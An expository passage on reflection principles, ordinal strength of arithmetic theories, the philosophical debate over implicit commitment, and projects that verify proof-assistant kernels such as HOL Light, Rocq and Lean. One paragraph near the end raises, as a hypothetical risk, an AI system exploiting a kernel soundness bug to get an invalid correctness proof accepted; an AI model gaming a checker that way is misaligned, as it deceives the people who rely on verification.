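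A program can apply a rule without having an axiom that the rule always works. Parikh's reflection rule and the corresponding axiom differ in the same way. But the people who decide whether to trust the program need a reason to trust the rule, and that reason would also support the axiom. The objection therefore seems right about people, though it does not affect the theorem about where the process stops. Beklemishev and Pakhomov similarly sympathise with Weaver's doubts but consider theories below Γ₀ important whether or not they capture predicative reasoning.

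### Measuring theories by iterated reflection

If we fix one standard notation system in advance, iterated reflection can measure a theory's strength, much as Turing had hoped. In the best-known result, Ulf Schmerl showed that if we start from primitive recursive arithmetic, which is weaker than PA, and add consistency statements through all stages below ε₀, we can prove exactly the same universal statements as in PA.

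Schmerl's more general theorem explains why ε₀ appears. Restrict uniform reflection to sentences of complexity n. Over primitive recursive arithmetic, α rounds of reflection for complexity n + 1 prove the same sentences of complexity n as ω^α rounds of reflection for complexity n. One round for complexity 4 can therefore be traded down as follows:

| Reflection for complexity | Rounds needed | Which sentences the two theories share |
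|---|---|---|
| 3 | ω | complexity 3 |
| 2 | ω^ω | complexity 2 |
| 1 (equivalent to consistency) | ω^(ω^ω) | universal statements |

Peano arithmetic (PA) is primitive recursive arithmetic plus one round of reflection for formulas of each complexity. Starting from higher complexities gives taller towers of ω, and the limit of these towers is ε₀.

Freund reaches the same result through infinite proofs, which may use the ω-rule to infer that P holds for every number from the premises P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. A finite proof can imitate one use of the rule when P is checkable. If the weak theory proves "for every n, P(n) is provable in this theory", then adding its consistency lets us conclude that P holds for every n. We can turn every PA-proof of a universal statement into an infinite proof of this kind. Removing the detours through complex intermediate statements makes the infinite proof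 taller, but its height stays below ε₀, and that height determines how many rounds of adding consistency are enough.

Conversely, PA proves each of these consistency statements separately, by transfinite induction up to any fixed ordinal below ε₀. It cannot prove the single statement that covers them all, because that statement implies PA's own consistency.

A user who trusts only primitive recursive arithmetic could therefore accept all of PA's universal theorems by accepting one further claim, that the standard ordering up to ε₀ is a well-ordering. Many useful claims about software are universal, such as "this program never divides by zero". Gerhard Gentzen's 1930s proof that PA is consistent relied on the same claim about ε₀ and otherwise used only elementary methods.

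Adding a single axiom to a theory can move it far up this scale. PA has measure ε₀ and PA + Con(PA) has measure ε₀·2, so the new axiom adds as many rounds of consistency over the weak base as the whole of PA does.

A single ordinal describes only a theory's universal theorems. In *Conservativity spectra and generalized Ignatiev model*, Beklemishev (2022) studies a longer description with one ordinal for each level of complexity. Each ordinal records how many rounds of reflection at that level the theory contains. PA has ε₀ in every place. PA + Con(PA) has ε₀·2 in the first place and ε₀ in the rest, because the added axiom is universal. Beklemishev determined exactly which sequences of ordinals can occur. The method extends beyond PA to theories with a series of truth predicates, for which Beklemishev and Pakhomov calculated strengths up to Γ₀.

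Iterated reflection also measures how much stronger a verifier becomes when it uses a more generous reflection rule. Kolmakov and Beklemishev considered a variant of Parikh's rule that accepts s once PA has proved that s follows from PA together with some true universal statement. The proof does not have to identify that statement. Unlike Parikh's rule, this one adds theorems. It proves exactly what ε₀ rounds of local reflection over PA prove. If the extra true statement may have any fixed complexity, the rule gives exactly one round of uniform reflection, a result they credit to Mingzhong Cai. A verifier can therefore move to a stronger theory through a seemingly minor change to its acceptance rule, without anyone adding an axiom.

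## Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

A consistent theory cannot prove its own reflection principles, so anyone who adds one needs a reason from outside the theory. The usual reason is that the principle only makes explicit what the theory's users already believed, since relying on a theory's theorems seems to involve believing they are true. Logicians and philosophers disagree about whether it does, and about which reflection principles would follow if it did.

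### The implicit commitment thesis

The idea that accepting a theory commits one to its soundness goes back to the first work on reflection principles. Halbach's *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2026) quotes Kreisel and Lévy, who in 1968 described a reflection principle as, roughly, the formal assertion that a system is sound. In 1991 Feferman wrote of ever larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory".

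In 2015 the philosopher Walter Dean stated the implicit commitment thesis, that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements in its language that the axioms do not prove. *Reflecting on believability* (Głowacki and Łełyk, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "committed". Dean means that the person is obliged to accept the further statements, while the philosopher Leon Horsten means only that the person is entitled to. A user who trusts a verifier's theory but refuses to add the statement that the theory is consistent is therefore making a mistake on Dean's reading but not on Horsten's.

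The thesis needs some restriction. Peano arithmetic (PA) with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but adding its own consistency statement produces a contradiction, so the unrestricted thesis would commit anyone who accepts this theory to every statement. Dean therefore considers only ω-consistent theories, which never prove that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks the property. Halbach objects that people must be able to tell whether their theory meets any such condition, and nobody can check this one by inspection.

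### The argument from truth

"All theorems of PA are true" seems to be more than an article of faith because there is an argument for it:

1. Every axiom of PA is true.
2. Each rule of inference leads from true sentences to true sentences.
3. Every line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. By induction on the number of lines, every theorem is true.

Logicians call the conclusion global reflection. Consistency follows, because 0 = 1 is not true. But PA cannot express the argument, since no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. We have to add a predicate, "true", and axioms for it. The standard axioms are compositional, meaning they determine a sentence's truth from its parts. For example, "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true, and "every number has P" is true exactly when P(n) is true for every n.

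These axioms are not enough. Step 3 applies induction to a property defined using the word "true", but PA's induction axioms cover only properties defined without that word. Step 1 has the same problem, because PA has infinitely many induction axioms. To show that the one for P is true, suppose that P(0) is true and that whenever P(n) is true, so is P(n + 1). We then need induction on "P(n) is true" to conclude that P(n) is true for every n.

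If we extend induction to properties that mention truth, the argument works, and the enlarged theory proves every reflection principle for PA discussed so far. Without this extension, we can prove no new arithmetical statements, even if we add step 1 as an axiom. In *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, Nicolai and Piazza (2018) take this from a theorem by Graham Leigh. A person can therefore accept that the axioms are true and that each use of a rule preserves truth, and still have no proof that all theorems are true.

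The argument thus presupposes that truth is a definite property of arithmetical sentences and that induction applies to it. Halbach suspects that people overlook these presuppositions, and that implicit commitment is "a delusion". On his account, when we accept a theory, we readily adopt a theory of truth with it, piece together an informal proof that the first theory is sound, and forget the extra assumptions. We then mistake the proof's conclusion for part of what we originally accepted.

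### Feferman's reflective closure

Feferman tried to define exactly how far the commitment extends with the reflective closure of PA, a single theory that adds a truth predicate to PA and allows induction on properties that mention truth. The predicate applies even to sentences that contain it, so "all theorems of PA are true" can itself be true. Repeating the argument from truth inside the theory then gives reflection on reflection, without a separate progression of theories.

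A self-applicable truth predicate must avoid the paradox created by the liar, a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not true. Feferman therefore uses partial predicates for truth and falsity, so some sentences can be neither true nor false. Logicians now call the theory KF, after Saul Kripke and Feferman. In the notation used above for Γ₀, KF proves the same arithmetical theorems as PA with transfinite induction below φ_α(0), where α is ε₀. A second version, the schematic closure, also proves theorems about an unspecified property and lets users substitute any property for it, including one defined in terms of truth. This version reaches Γ₀, as the autonomous progression does.

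PA therefore has two reflective closures of very different strength, depending on how freely one may substitute into its theorems. This supports Halbach's view that such results show how much a particular resource lets us prove, rather than what we accepted when we accepted PA.

The closure also raises the original question again, because someone who accepts KF may ask whether its theorems are true. *Iterated Reflection over Full Disquotational Truth* (Fischer, Nicolai and Horsten, 2017) explains that if we add that all theorems of KF are true, the truth predicate has to apply to a contradiction. This happens because KF uses classical logic and so proves "the liar or its negation", although neither need be true. Adding uniform reflection does not have this effect. The paper avoids the mismatch by using a weaker logic, in which the two forms of reflection coincide for a wide class of theories.

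### Theories accepted for reasons that stop there

Dean objects that some people accept a theory for reasons that justify its theorems and nothing more. Dean calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not require accepting statements the theory cannot prove.

One example is the finitist, who avoids assumptions about infinite totalities. William Tait argued that finitist reasoning is exactly what primitive recursive arithmetic can prove. Uniform reflection, even for the weaker elementary arithmetic, yields all of PA's induction. That is enough to define the Ackermann function, which grows too fast to be computed by any program whose loops all have limits fixed beforehand. So on Tait's account, a finitist who accepted uniform reflection would no longer be a finitist.

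Dean's other example comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA captures the truths we can perceive directly by grasping the structure of the natural numbers. On this view, truths that PA cannot prove, such as the Paris–Harrington principle, involve hidden higher-order concepts. Uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to transfinite induction up to ε₀, so on Isaacson's view it also goes beyond what we can perceive directly.

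Nicolai and Piazza add the more extreme case of Edward Nelson, who doubted that 2ⁿ exists for every n. They take a weak theory that Nelson could accept and add reflection for pure logic, which says that whatever logic proves without axioms holds. The resulting theory contains all of PA, so it proves that 2ⁿ exists for every n. The weak theory has finitely many axioms, which we can join into one sentence A. For a suitable property P that holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, logic alone proves "if A, then P(n)" for each n. Reflection then gives P(n) for all n at once.

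The finitist example is open to challenge. In *Finitism = PRA?*, Schirn and Niebergall dispute Tait's claim that the finitist functions are exactly the primitive recursive ones. But Dean's argument needs only one stable theory, and Isaacson's position does not depend on Tait's.

Defenders of the thesis could also restrict it to local reflection, as Brauer (2022) does with an argument based on mathematical certainty. Local reflection is too weak to yield full induction, but it would still commit Isaacson to more than PA, because it proves PA's consistency.

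### A core that proves nothing new about numbers

Nicolai and Piazza accept Dean's examples but keep the thesis by changing what the commitment is. In their view, everyone who accepts a theory is committed to its semantic core, which consists of the compositional axioms for truth and the statement that all the theory's non-logical axioms are true. The core does not extend induction to formulas that contain the truth predicate. By Leigh's theorem, if a theory includes elementary arithmetic and its axioms come from a fixed template, as PA's induction axioms do, then adding the core yields no new arithmetical theorems, and therefore no new reflection principle in the language of arithmetic.

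Any further commitments depend on why the person accepts the theory. For Isaacson there are none, while Feferman adds enough to reach KF. Nicolai and Piazza do not explore what accepting the core would in turn commit someone to.

Nicolai and Mateusz Łełyk later identified a weakness in this proposal. In *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), they rewrite PA as elementary arithmetic plus uniform reflection for elementary arithmetic, a theory with the same theorems. The core for this version includes the claim that every axiom of the form "if elementary arithmetic proves s, then s" is true. With the compositional axioms, this implies that everything elementary arithmetic proves is true. By a result of Cezary Cieśliński, it follows that everything PA proves is true.

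The core is therefore harmless or very strong depending on how we write down the same theory. The axioms of the rewritten version do not come from a fixed template, so neither Leigh's theorem nor Nicolai and Piazza's proposal applies to it. But someone who knows the two versions are equivalent would need a reason to regard only one as a guide to their commitments.

### Two axioms for commitment

Łełyk and Nicolai defend a stronger thesis. They propose two conditions on what someone who accepts a theory T is committed to:

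- Invariance: if a simple procedure turns every proof in another theory into a proof in T, and elementary arithmetic can prove that it does, then accepting T brings all the commitments of that other theory.
- Axiomatic reflection: if elementary arithmetic proves that P(n) is an axiom of T for every n, then accepting T commits one to "every number has P".

Either condition alone is compatible with having no commitments beyond T's own theorems, at least for ordinary theories such as PA. Together they give uniform reflection for any property P:

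1. As noted earlier, T proves "if p codes a proof of P(n), then P(n)" for any particular numbers p and n. Elementary arithmetic can prove that T proves all these sentences.
2. Let U be elementary arithmetic with all these sentences as extra axioms. Proofs in U can be turned into proofs in T, so by invariance T carries the commitments of U.
3. Elementary arithmetic proves that the sentence for p and n is an axiom of U, whatever p and n are. By axiomatic reflection, U carries a commitment to the statement for all p and n together, which is uniform reflection for P.

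The two conditions guarantee one round of uniform reflection and nothing stronger. In a sequel, *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) repeat the step and obtain every round below ω². They conjecture that the method reaches at least ω^ω.

Łełyk and Nicolai also argue that both conditions preserve justified belief, so someone who justifiably believes T can also justifiably believe its uniform reflection principle. This is less convincing for the two conditions together than for each separately. We may plausibly generalise over axioms we accept directly, but we accept the axioms of U only because T proves each of them, so generalising over them means trusting T's proofs in general. Invariance therefore removes the distinction between axioms and theorems that made axiomatic reflection look modest, and a defender of Dean can reasonably refuse to apply the two conditions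 together.

Their reply to Dean is more persuasive. They argue that nobody can accept PA as a whole without a general notion of what counts as one of its axioms. Tait's finitist may avoid this requirement, since Tait admits that a finitist cannot formulate primitive recursive arithmetic as a system and can only follow its proofs one at a time. Someone who installs a verifier for that theory cannot use the same defence, because the program contains a complete description of the axioms and the user intends to rely on verdicts it has not yet given.

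### Believability and entitlement

Cieśliński starts from a weaker attitude than belief. To accept a theory is to believe that for each of its theorems there is a reason that would normally be good enough for believing it. Cieśliński calls such a statement believable and gives axioms for the notion, which Łełyk and Nicolai summarise:

- Every theorem of T is believable.
- If A and "if A, then B" are believable, so is B.
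- If it is believable that P(n) is believable for every n, then "every number has P" is believable.

There is also a rule: once we have proved a statement in this theory of believability, we may infer that it is believable.

Uniform reflection follows from the same sentences as before. For each p and n, T proves "if p codes a proof of P(n), then P(n)", so each of these sentences is believable. We have just proved that they are all believable, so by the rule that statement is believable too. The third axiom then makes the general statement, "for all p and n, if p codes a proof of P(n), then P(n)", believable. Repeating the process gives uniform reflection through all the finite stages.

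The conclusion is only that reflection is believable, meaning that we should believe it unless we have a reason to reject it. A statement and its negation can both be believable. Łełyk and Nicolai's main criticism is that accepting T does not obviously justify the rule that treats a proof in the theory of believability as a good reason to believe its conclusion. They show that if we may apply the rule only once, and only to theorems of T, then for theories such as PA the system makes no new arithmetical statement believable. All the extra strength comes from trusting the theory of believability itself. Głowacki and Łełyk nevertheless argue that this theory's formal properties make it better than its main competitors.

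Horsten argues that we can be warranted in accepting the reflection principle without deriving it. Someone who sees a sphere can be warranted in believing that it is one without having an argument, and philosophers call this kind of warrant entitlement. Horsten regards the reflection principle as a presupposition of the project of proving things in a theory. On a standard account by Crispin Wright, we are entitled to such a presupposition if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

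The commitment would cover the theory's consistency and, in work by Horsten and Leigh, uniform reflection. They repeatedly add uniform reflection to a simple theory of truth with axioms such as "'1 + 1 = 2' is true exactly when 1 + 1 = 2". After a few rounds, they can derive the compositional axioms that the argument from truth has to assume.

Łełyk and Nicolai reply that their two conditions do provide a more secure justification. Halbach's more basic complaint is that soundness proofs are not trivial, and that people have made bad mistakes even in formulating systems of logic. This is a serious problem for anyone extending a verifier, since we may have no particular reason to doubt a new set of rules simply because nobody has examined it closely.

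### Reflecting into a contradiction

Halbach also gives an example in which repeated reflection goes wrong even though the starting theory is reasonable. That theory is PA with a truth predicate that obeys the compositional rules for "not", "and" and "every", even for sentences about truth. Its induction scheme includes formulas that contain the truth predicate. The theory proves that everything provable by logic is true, and it adds no theorems of arithmetic to PA.

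One can extend the theory by adding the statement that all its theorems are true, then add the same statement about the new theory, and so on. Every arithmetical statement proved at a finite stage is true. But the union of the finite stages is ω-inconsistent, and adding the statement that all the union's theorems are true makes it inconsistent.

The earlier argument that reflection preserves soundness does not apply here because it requires the sentences to have a fixed meaning, and no interpretation of "true" over the ordinary numbers satisfies all the finite stages. Halbach concedes that one could call the first theory unreasonable, but asks what makes it so. At the least, checking that a theory's arithmetical theorems are true is not enough to make repeated reflection on it safe.

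### Adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic

Suppose someone trusts PA and is asked to add Con(PA) to a verifier. On Feferman's view, they should add it, along with much more. PA proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for each n, which is Artemov's series of consistency statements, and Łełyk and Nicolai's conditions lead directly from that series to the single sentence Con(PA). For Cieśliński, Con(PA) is believable, so the person should accept it unless they have a reason not to. Horsten would let them add it without proof.

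A follower of Isaacson may accept Con(PA) too, but as a piece of infinitary mathematics that needs its own justification. Nicolai and Piazza agree that Con(PA) does not follow from accepting PA alone. The dispute is therefore about whether trusting PA is enough to justify Con(PA), and nobody in it recommends rejecting the axiom.

Whether accepting PA commits someone to its soundness depends on why they trust it, and especially why they trust its induction axioms. Nicolai and Piazza quote Hartry Field's explanation that induction holds because the numbers are in a line and each has only finitely many predecessors. This reason applies to any definite property, so someone who trusts induction on this ground and thinks arithmetical truth is definite can use the argument from truth to prove Con(PA). They would be adding the assumption about truth, as Halbach insists, but refusing induction for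 that one word would be arbitrary. The finitist's position is different because they already restrict induction to a narrow class of properties for a principled reason.

Refusing the axiom would also not protect this person. If Con(PA) is false, PA already proves 0 = 1 and everything else. If Con(PA) is true and PA proves only true statements, PA with the new axiom does too. The axiom could add false theorems only if PA were consistent but already proved something false, and a person who trusts PA's theorems has ruled that out. Someone who uses PA merely as a tool, without believing its theorems, has not ruled it out. *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* (Castaldo and Głowacki, 2024) treats that attitude as a separate case with its own commitments.

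## Proving a kernel correct inside a proof assistant

A user who trusts a theory still depends on a program to apply it. Kernels are short enough that people can prove them correct, and a proof assistant can check the proof, as HOL4 did for Milawa. The kernels of HOL Light, Rocq and Lean are harder to prove correct because their logics are much stronger than Milawa's. In most of the work on them, the system that checks the proof uses the same logic as the kernel, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what the proof can show.

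### The three parts of a correctness proof

Call the system that checks the proof the host. A full correctness proof has three parts:

1. The logic. Define the kernel's formulas and rules in the host, so that "the rules derive p" becomes a precise claim.
2. The model. Give every formula a meaning, usually in terms of sets, and prove that the rules derive only formulas that are true under it. A contradiction is not true, so the logic is consistent.
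3. The program. Prove that whenever the kernel accepts p, the rules derive p.

For example, one rule of higher-order logic derives f(x) = g(y) from f = g and x = y. The rule is sound in the model because f and g denote the same function and x and y the same element. But f(x) is meaningful only if x has the type that f takes as input. The proof about the program must therefore show that the kernel checks the types before it returns the new theorem, because without this check the kernel would be unsound even though its logic is sound.

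Gödel's theorem obstructs only the second part. A host can prove that a kernel for its own logic accepts only what the rules derive, just as an old checker can prove that a faster one accepts nothing new. But the second part implies consistency, so a consistent host cannot prove it for its own logic. Each project must therefore verify a weaker logic, add an assumption or omit this part.

### HOL Light without infinity

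HOL Light's logic has two basic types, truth values and "individuals", from which users build function types. Its axioms include the existence of infinitely many individuals. The kernel is a short OCaml program. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) describes a correctness proof, written in HOL Light itself, for a detailed model of this kernel.

The model interprets each type as a set and each function type as the set of all functions between two such sets. It therefore needs a supply of sets, I, which must be larger than the set of individuals. Whenever a set is smaller than I, the set of all its subsets must be smaller than I too.

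Without the axiom of infinity, the individuals can form a finite set. The natural numbers can then serve as I, because a finite set has only finitely many subsets. HOL can construct the natural numbers, so it proves that HOL without infinity is consistent.

With the axiom of infinity, the set I must be larger than the set of natural numbers, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL can construct each of these sets but cannot prove that any set is larger than all of them. Harrison added an axiom that such a set exists, and with it HOL proves that full HOL is consistent.

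The two proofs are otherwise identical. Mistakes in kernels usually concern variables, substitution or types, and most such mistakes would make HOL inconsistent even without the axiom of infinity. The first proof, which needs no new axiom, is enough to rule those out.

Harrison's proof left out the rules for making definitions, and it covered functions modeled on the OCaml code, with slight changes, instead of the code itself.

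### Definitions, and Candle

A rule for definitions that is too permissive can make a logic inconsistent. Suppose a user defines the constant c as "type A has at least two elements", where A is a type variable that can stand for any type. Then c is true when A is the type of truth values and false when A is a type with one element, so one can prove that true equals false. HOL kernels prevent this by rejecting any definition that mentions a type variable that does not appear in the type of the new constant.

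*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) extends Harrison's proof to the rules for definitions, using HOL4 as the host. This is difficult because the truth of a formula depends on which definitions the user has made. In an earlier version, the team verified Freek Wiedijk's variant of the logic, in which every term carries its own definitions, and then translated ordinary HOL into it. The 2016 proof instead keeps a list of current definitions.

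The team also handled the missing set differently. They proved that if a suitable universe of sets exists, then every formula the rules derive is true. HOL4 cannot prove that such a universe exists if the universe must contain an infinite set. This condition is safer than Harrison's new axiom because, if the condition is false, the theorem becomes useless but the host remains consistent.

To connect the logic to a program, the researchers defined the kernel's functions in HOL4 and used a tool to translate them into CakeML, a version of ML with a verified compiler. The tool also proves that the resulting code matches the functions. This work led to Candle, a verified version of HOL Light released in 2022. The proof does not cover HOL Light's original OCaml kernel, which is separate code.

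A proof that s is true in the model does not establish s in the host, because the model's numbers are sets that represent numbers, while s is about the host's numbers. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) connected the two, so that the host can conclude s from a proof of s in the HOL it has formalised. By Löb's theorem, a consistent host cannot do this for every s without a further assumption. They assumed that a "large enough" type exists, and tried to give this assumption the same content as the existence of an inaccessible cardinal.

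### MetaRocq and normalisation

Rocq and Lean use type theory, in which a proposition is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the proposition. Types can contain calculations, so the kernel must also check whether two expressions compute to the same result. For instance, it accepts a proof of P(4) as a proof of P(2 + 2). Logicians call this relation definitional equality, and much of the code in such a kernel tests for it.

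MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project to build a verified type checker for Rocq in Rocq. Its proof assumes normalisation, meaning that every expression with a valid type reaches a final form after finitely many steps of computation. The kernel needs this property to ensure that its comparisons end. But normalisation also implies consistency, because a proof of a false proposition would have a final form, and one can show directly that no final form is such a proof. If Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove normalisation for its own theory either, and the MetaRocq team had to assume it.

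MetaRocq also takes for granted Rocq's check that recursive functions terminate. Carneiro notes that errors in this check have made Rocq unsound in the past, so the assumption covers one of the riskier parts of the kernel.

With these assumptions, the researchers proved that the checker is complete as well as sound, so it accepts every expression that the rules allow. The work also exposed a bug in Rocq involving strengthening, the principle that removing an unused variable does not change what the rules can derive. The checker does not yet support all of Rocq. According to Carneiro, it cannot check Rocq's standard library because it lacks two features, including eta-conversion, which treats f and "the function that takes x to f(x)" as equal.

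### A set-theoretic model of Lean

A proof about Lean cannot assume normalisation, because normalisation fails in Lean's theory. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found an expression in a similar theory whose computation never ends, and Carneiro gives a related example that would keep Lean's equality test running forever. Lean's consistency therefore cannot be derived from normalisation, although an endless computation does not itself yield a proof of a false statement.

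In his 2019 master's thesis, Carneiro instead proved Lean's theory consistent by building a model of it from sets. Lean sorts its types into an infinite series of universes. The lowest contains the propositions, and each higher universe must contain every type that Lean's rules can build from the types in it. In the model, a false proposition is the empty set and a true one is a set with one element. Each higher universe is a set large enough to be closed under Lean's constructions. Making its size an inaccessible cardinal guarantees this.

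Any proof uses only finitely many universes, so a Lean proof of a contradiction would give a contradiction in standard set theory with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Lean's theory is therefore consistent if, for every n, standard set theory with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. This assumption is as weak as possible, because Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to build models of these set theories inside a theory that Lean's includes.

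Consistency does not guarantee that Lean's theorems are true. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), Bresolin and Mamino ask whether someone who believes in the inaccessible cardinals should accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They answer yes, because they prove that a statement about numbers and sets of numbers is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in set theory with these cardinals.

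Both directions of the proof involve models:

- From set theory to Lean: if set theory proves s, then s holds in Werner's model. Lean can prove that the numbers in that model correspond to its own, so it proves s. Bresolin and Mamino checked the second step in Lean.
- From Lean to set theory: if Lean proves s, then s holds in Carneiro's model. Set theory can prove that the model's numbers correspond to ordinary numbers, so it proves s.

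For each n, this equivalence needs a separate axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. The single statement that there are infinitely many is stronger, because it implies that Lean is consistent, which Lean cannot prove.

### Reducing inductive types to trees

Carneiro's model has to give a meaning to every inductive type. Users declare an inductive type by listing the ways to construct its elements. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural number. Lean uses the declaration to create a recursor, the function users need for induction and recursion on the new type.

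To avoid interpreting every possible declaration, Carneiro translated inductive types into W-types, which Per Martin-Löf introduced. The elements of a W-type are trees with no infinite path. Each node has a label that determines how many branches leave it. The natural numbers need only two labels, "zero" with no branches and "successor" with one. The number 2 is a successor node that leads to another successor node, which leads to a zero node. After the translation, the model has to interpret only W-types and a few simpler constructions.

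Other translations can make the kernel itself simpler. In Lean, users can declare several types that refer to one another, such as even and odd numbers. They can also declare nested types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. We can turn this nested type into two types that refer to each other, "tree" and "list of trees", and then combine them into a single type whose elements carry a tag showing which of the two they belong to.

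Lean 3 did these translations outside its kernel, which had to check only the resulting single type. A mistake in the translation could give users the wrong type but could not make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean 4's developers moved the translations into the kernel for speed. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how this code turned out to be unsound in July 2026. To process a nested type, the kernel created an auxiliary type. If a parameter did not appear in any data the type stored, it disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the value supplied for it. Someone could put an invalid expression there and use it to prove a contradiction.

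Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) criticises type theories for building so much into their kernels instead of deriving it. HOL provers derive inductive types from a few basic rules, using code outside the kernel. This difference helps explain why Harrison could verify most of HOL Light's kernel in 2006, while a comparable result for Lean took until 2026.

### Lean4Lean

Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean written in Lean. It closely follows the official kernel, which is written in C++, so that a proof about one is also evidence about the other. In Carneiro's test, Lean4Lean checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in 58.8 minutes, compared with 44.5 minutes for the official kernel. On two smaller libraries it was 21% and 40% slower.

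Lean4Lean uses two definitions of an expression. The first is simple and is used to state the rules of the logic. The second, which the official kernel shares, includes features for speed, such as storing large numbers directly instead of as repeated successors. Carneiro defined when an expression of the second kind represents one of the first. By one of the correctness theorems, for example, if the equality test returns "true" for two valid expressions, then the equality of the expressions they represent can be derived from the rules.

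Lean normally requires a proof that a recursive function terminates, but type checking in Lean does not always terminate. Carneiro therefore made the checker stop with an error after 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough for all of Mathlib. The theorems apply only when the checker returns an answer, so they need no assumption about normalisation.

#### A bug that a failed proof revealed

The official kernel stores a short summary with each expression so that it does not have to search the whole expression repeatedly. Part of the summary records whether the expression depends on variables from outside it. Carneiro tried to prove that the summary is always right but could not, because a large enough expression overflows the fixed-size field that holds the summary.

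The code did check for overflow, but when it found one, it printed an error message and continued with a summary of zero, which means that there are no such variables. A related summary, for expressions that name universes, had the same flaw. If someone wrapped a universe variable in about 16.8 million operations that leave its value unchanged, the kernel would treat the result as containing no variable. This made the kernel unsound, because one could then prove that two different universes are equal.

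The developers changed the code so that the program crashes when the overflow occurs. This protects users but leaves a problem in Carneiro's proof, which assumes that the stored number equals the number it should represent. In Lean's logic, one can still prove that the stored number is always below a fixed limit, while the number it should represent has no limit. The assumption is therefore false, although only for expressions that the program can never process. In principle, a false assumption can be used to prove anything, so trust in the finished parts of the proof depends partly on someone confirming that they use the assumption only for expressions that can occur.

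#### What Lean4Lean has not proved

Carneiro has verified the four main functions of the type checker, which test equality, compute and work out types, for a fixed collection of definitions and theorems. Several important parts remain:

- Inductive types. The checker handles them, but the formal rules do not yet say exactly what a declaration should add to the logic.
- Adding a definition or theorem to the collection. Nobody can use a kernel without this step.
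- Unique typing, the claim that if an expression has two types, those types are equal. The proof that the checker is correct needs some form of it.
- Lean's soundness in the set-theoretic model. In January 2026, the abstract of Carneiro's talk on the project listed this proof as not yet formalised.

The 2019 thesis included a proof of unique typing, but Carneiro later found a mistake in it. The proof sorts derivations into numbered levels. It requires that substituting a level-j expression into a level-i one gives a result no higher than the larger of i and j, but the result can be as high as i + j. Carneiro still expects unique typing to hold, and the consistency result does not depend on it. The mistake was in a proof written for human readers, which is a good reason to formalise the theory as well as the program.

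In August 2026, de Moura reported that the proof still did not cover inductive types. Lean4Lean's code for nested types is a port of the official kernel's, so it also had the July bug. De Moura expects that completing the verification would have exposed the bug, which is plausible because Carneiro found the overflow bug that way. Until someone finishes the proof, the unverified part can contain the same mistakes as the official kernel.

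### con-leche

A more complete result appeared in October 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced con-leche as the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean.

The theorem states that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a set-theoretic model based on Carneiro's. The official Lean kernel checked the proof. Gödel's theorem requires such a proof to use an outside assumption, and this one assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent.

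For some theorems, this assumption is all a user needs. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people checked with con-leche (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a universal statement, and a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic proves no false universal statements. The twin prime conjecture is not known to be equivalent to one, so to accept a Lean proof of it, a user must also believe that what the set theory proves about numbers is true, as in Bresolin and Mamino's argument.

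The theorem about con-leche covers only what the kernel accepts. A kernel that rejected everything would also satisfy it, so con-leche's usefulness has to be shown by running it. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. On Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares Lean checkers, it declines to process a few of the test files.

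Con-leche could still go wrong if Lean compiled it incorrectly. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

Writing a checker in Lean makes such a proof possible but does not provide one. The Arena also lists ind-models, a checker written in Lean. In late November 2026, it gave the right answer on every test with a defined outcome, but its developers do not appear to have published a correctness proof.

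### Using the same system or a different one

Verifying a kernel in its own system has a practical advantage. Lean is a programming language as well as a prover, so the theorems about Lean4Lean and con-leche are about the functions that actually run. Harrison, by contrast, had to describe an OCaml program in HOL, and any mismatch between the description and the program would weaken his result.

The disadvantage is that the argument is circular, since a bug in the official Lean kernel might let it accept an invalid proof that con-leche is correct. A person writing the proof would have to make a mistake that happened to match the bug, but an AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find the bug and use it. Breitner reports that people worried about this in 2026, but has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

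Independent checkers offer some protection against an invalid correctness proof. Lean Kernel Arena includes the con-leche project among its large test files, and most of the checkers it lists accept the file. If the file contains the correctness proof, the proof could be invalid only if all of these checkers wrongly accepted it. Con-leche also accepts the file, but this adds little assurance because a faulty kernel might accept an invalid proof of its own correctness.

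Verifying the kernel in a different program that uses the same logic, such as using HOL4 to verify a HOL Light kernel, removes much of this circularity. A mistake in HOL Light's code cannot affect a proof that HOL4 checks, unless HOL4 contains a similar mistake. But if higher-order logic itself were inconsistent, HOL4 could prove any kernel correct.

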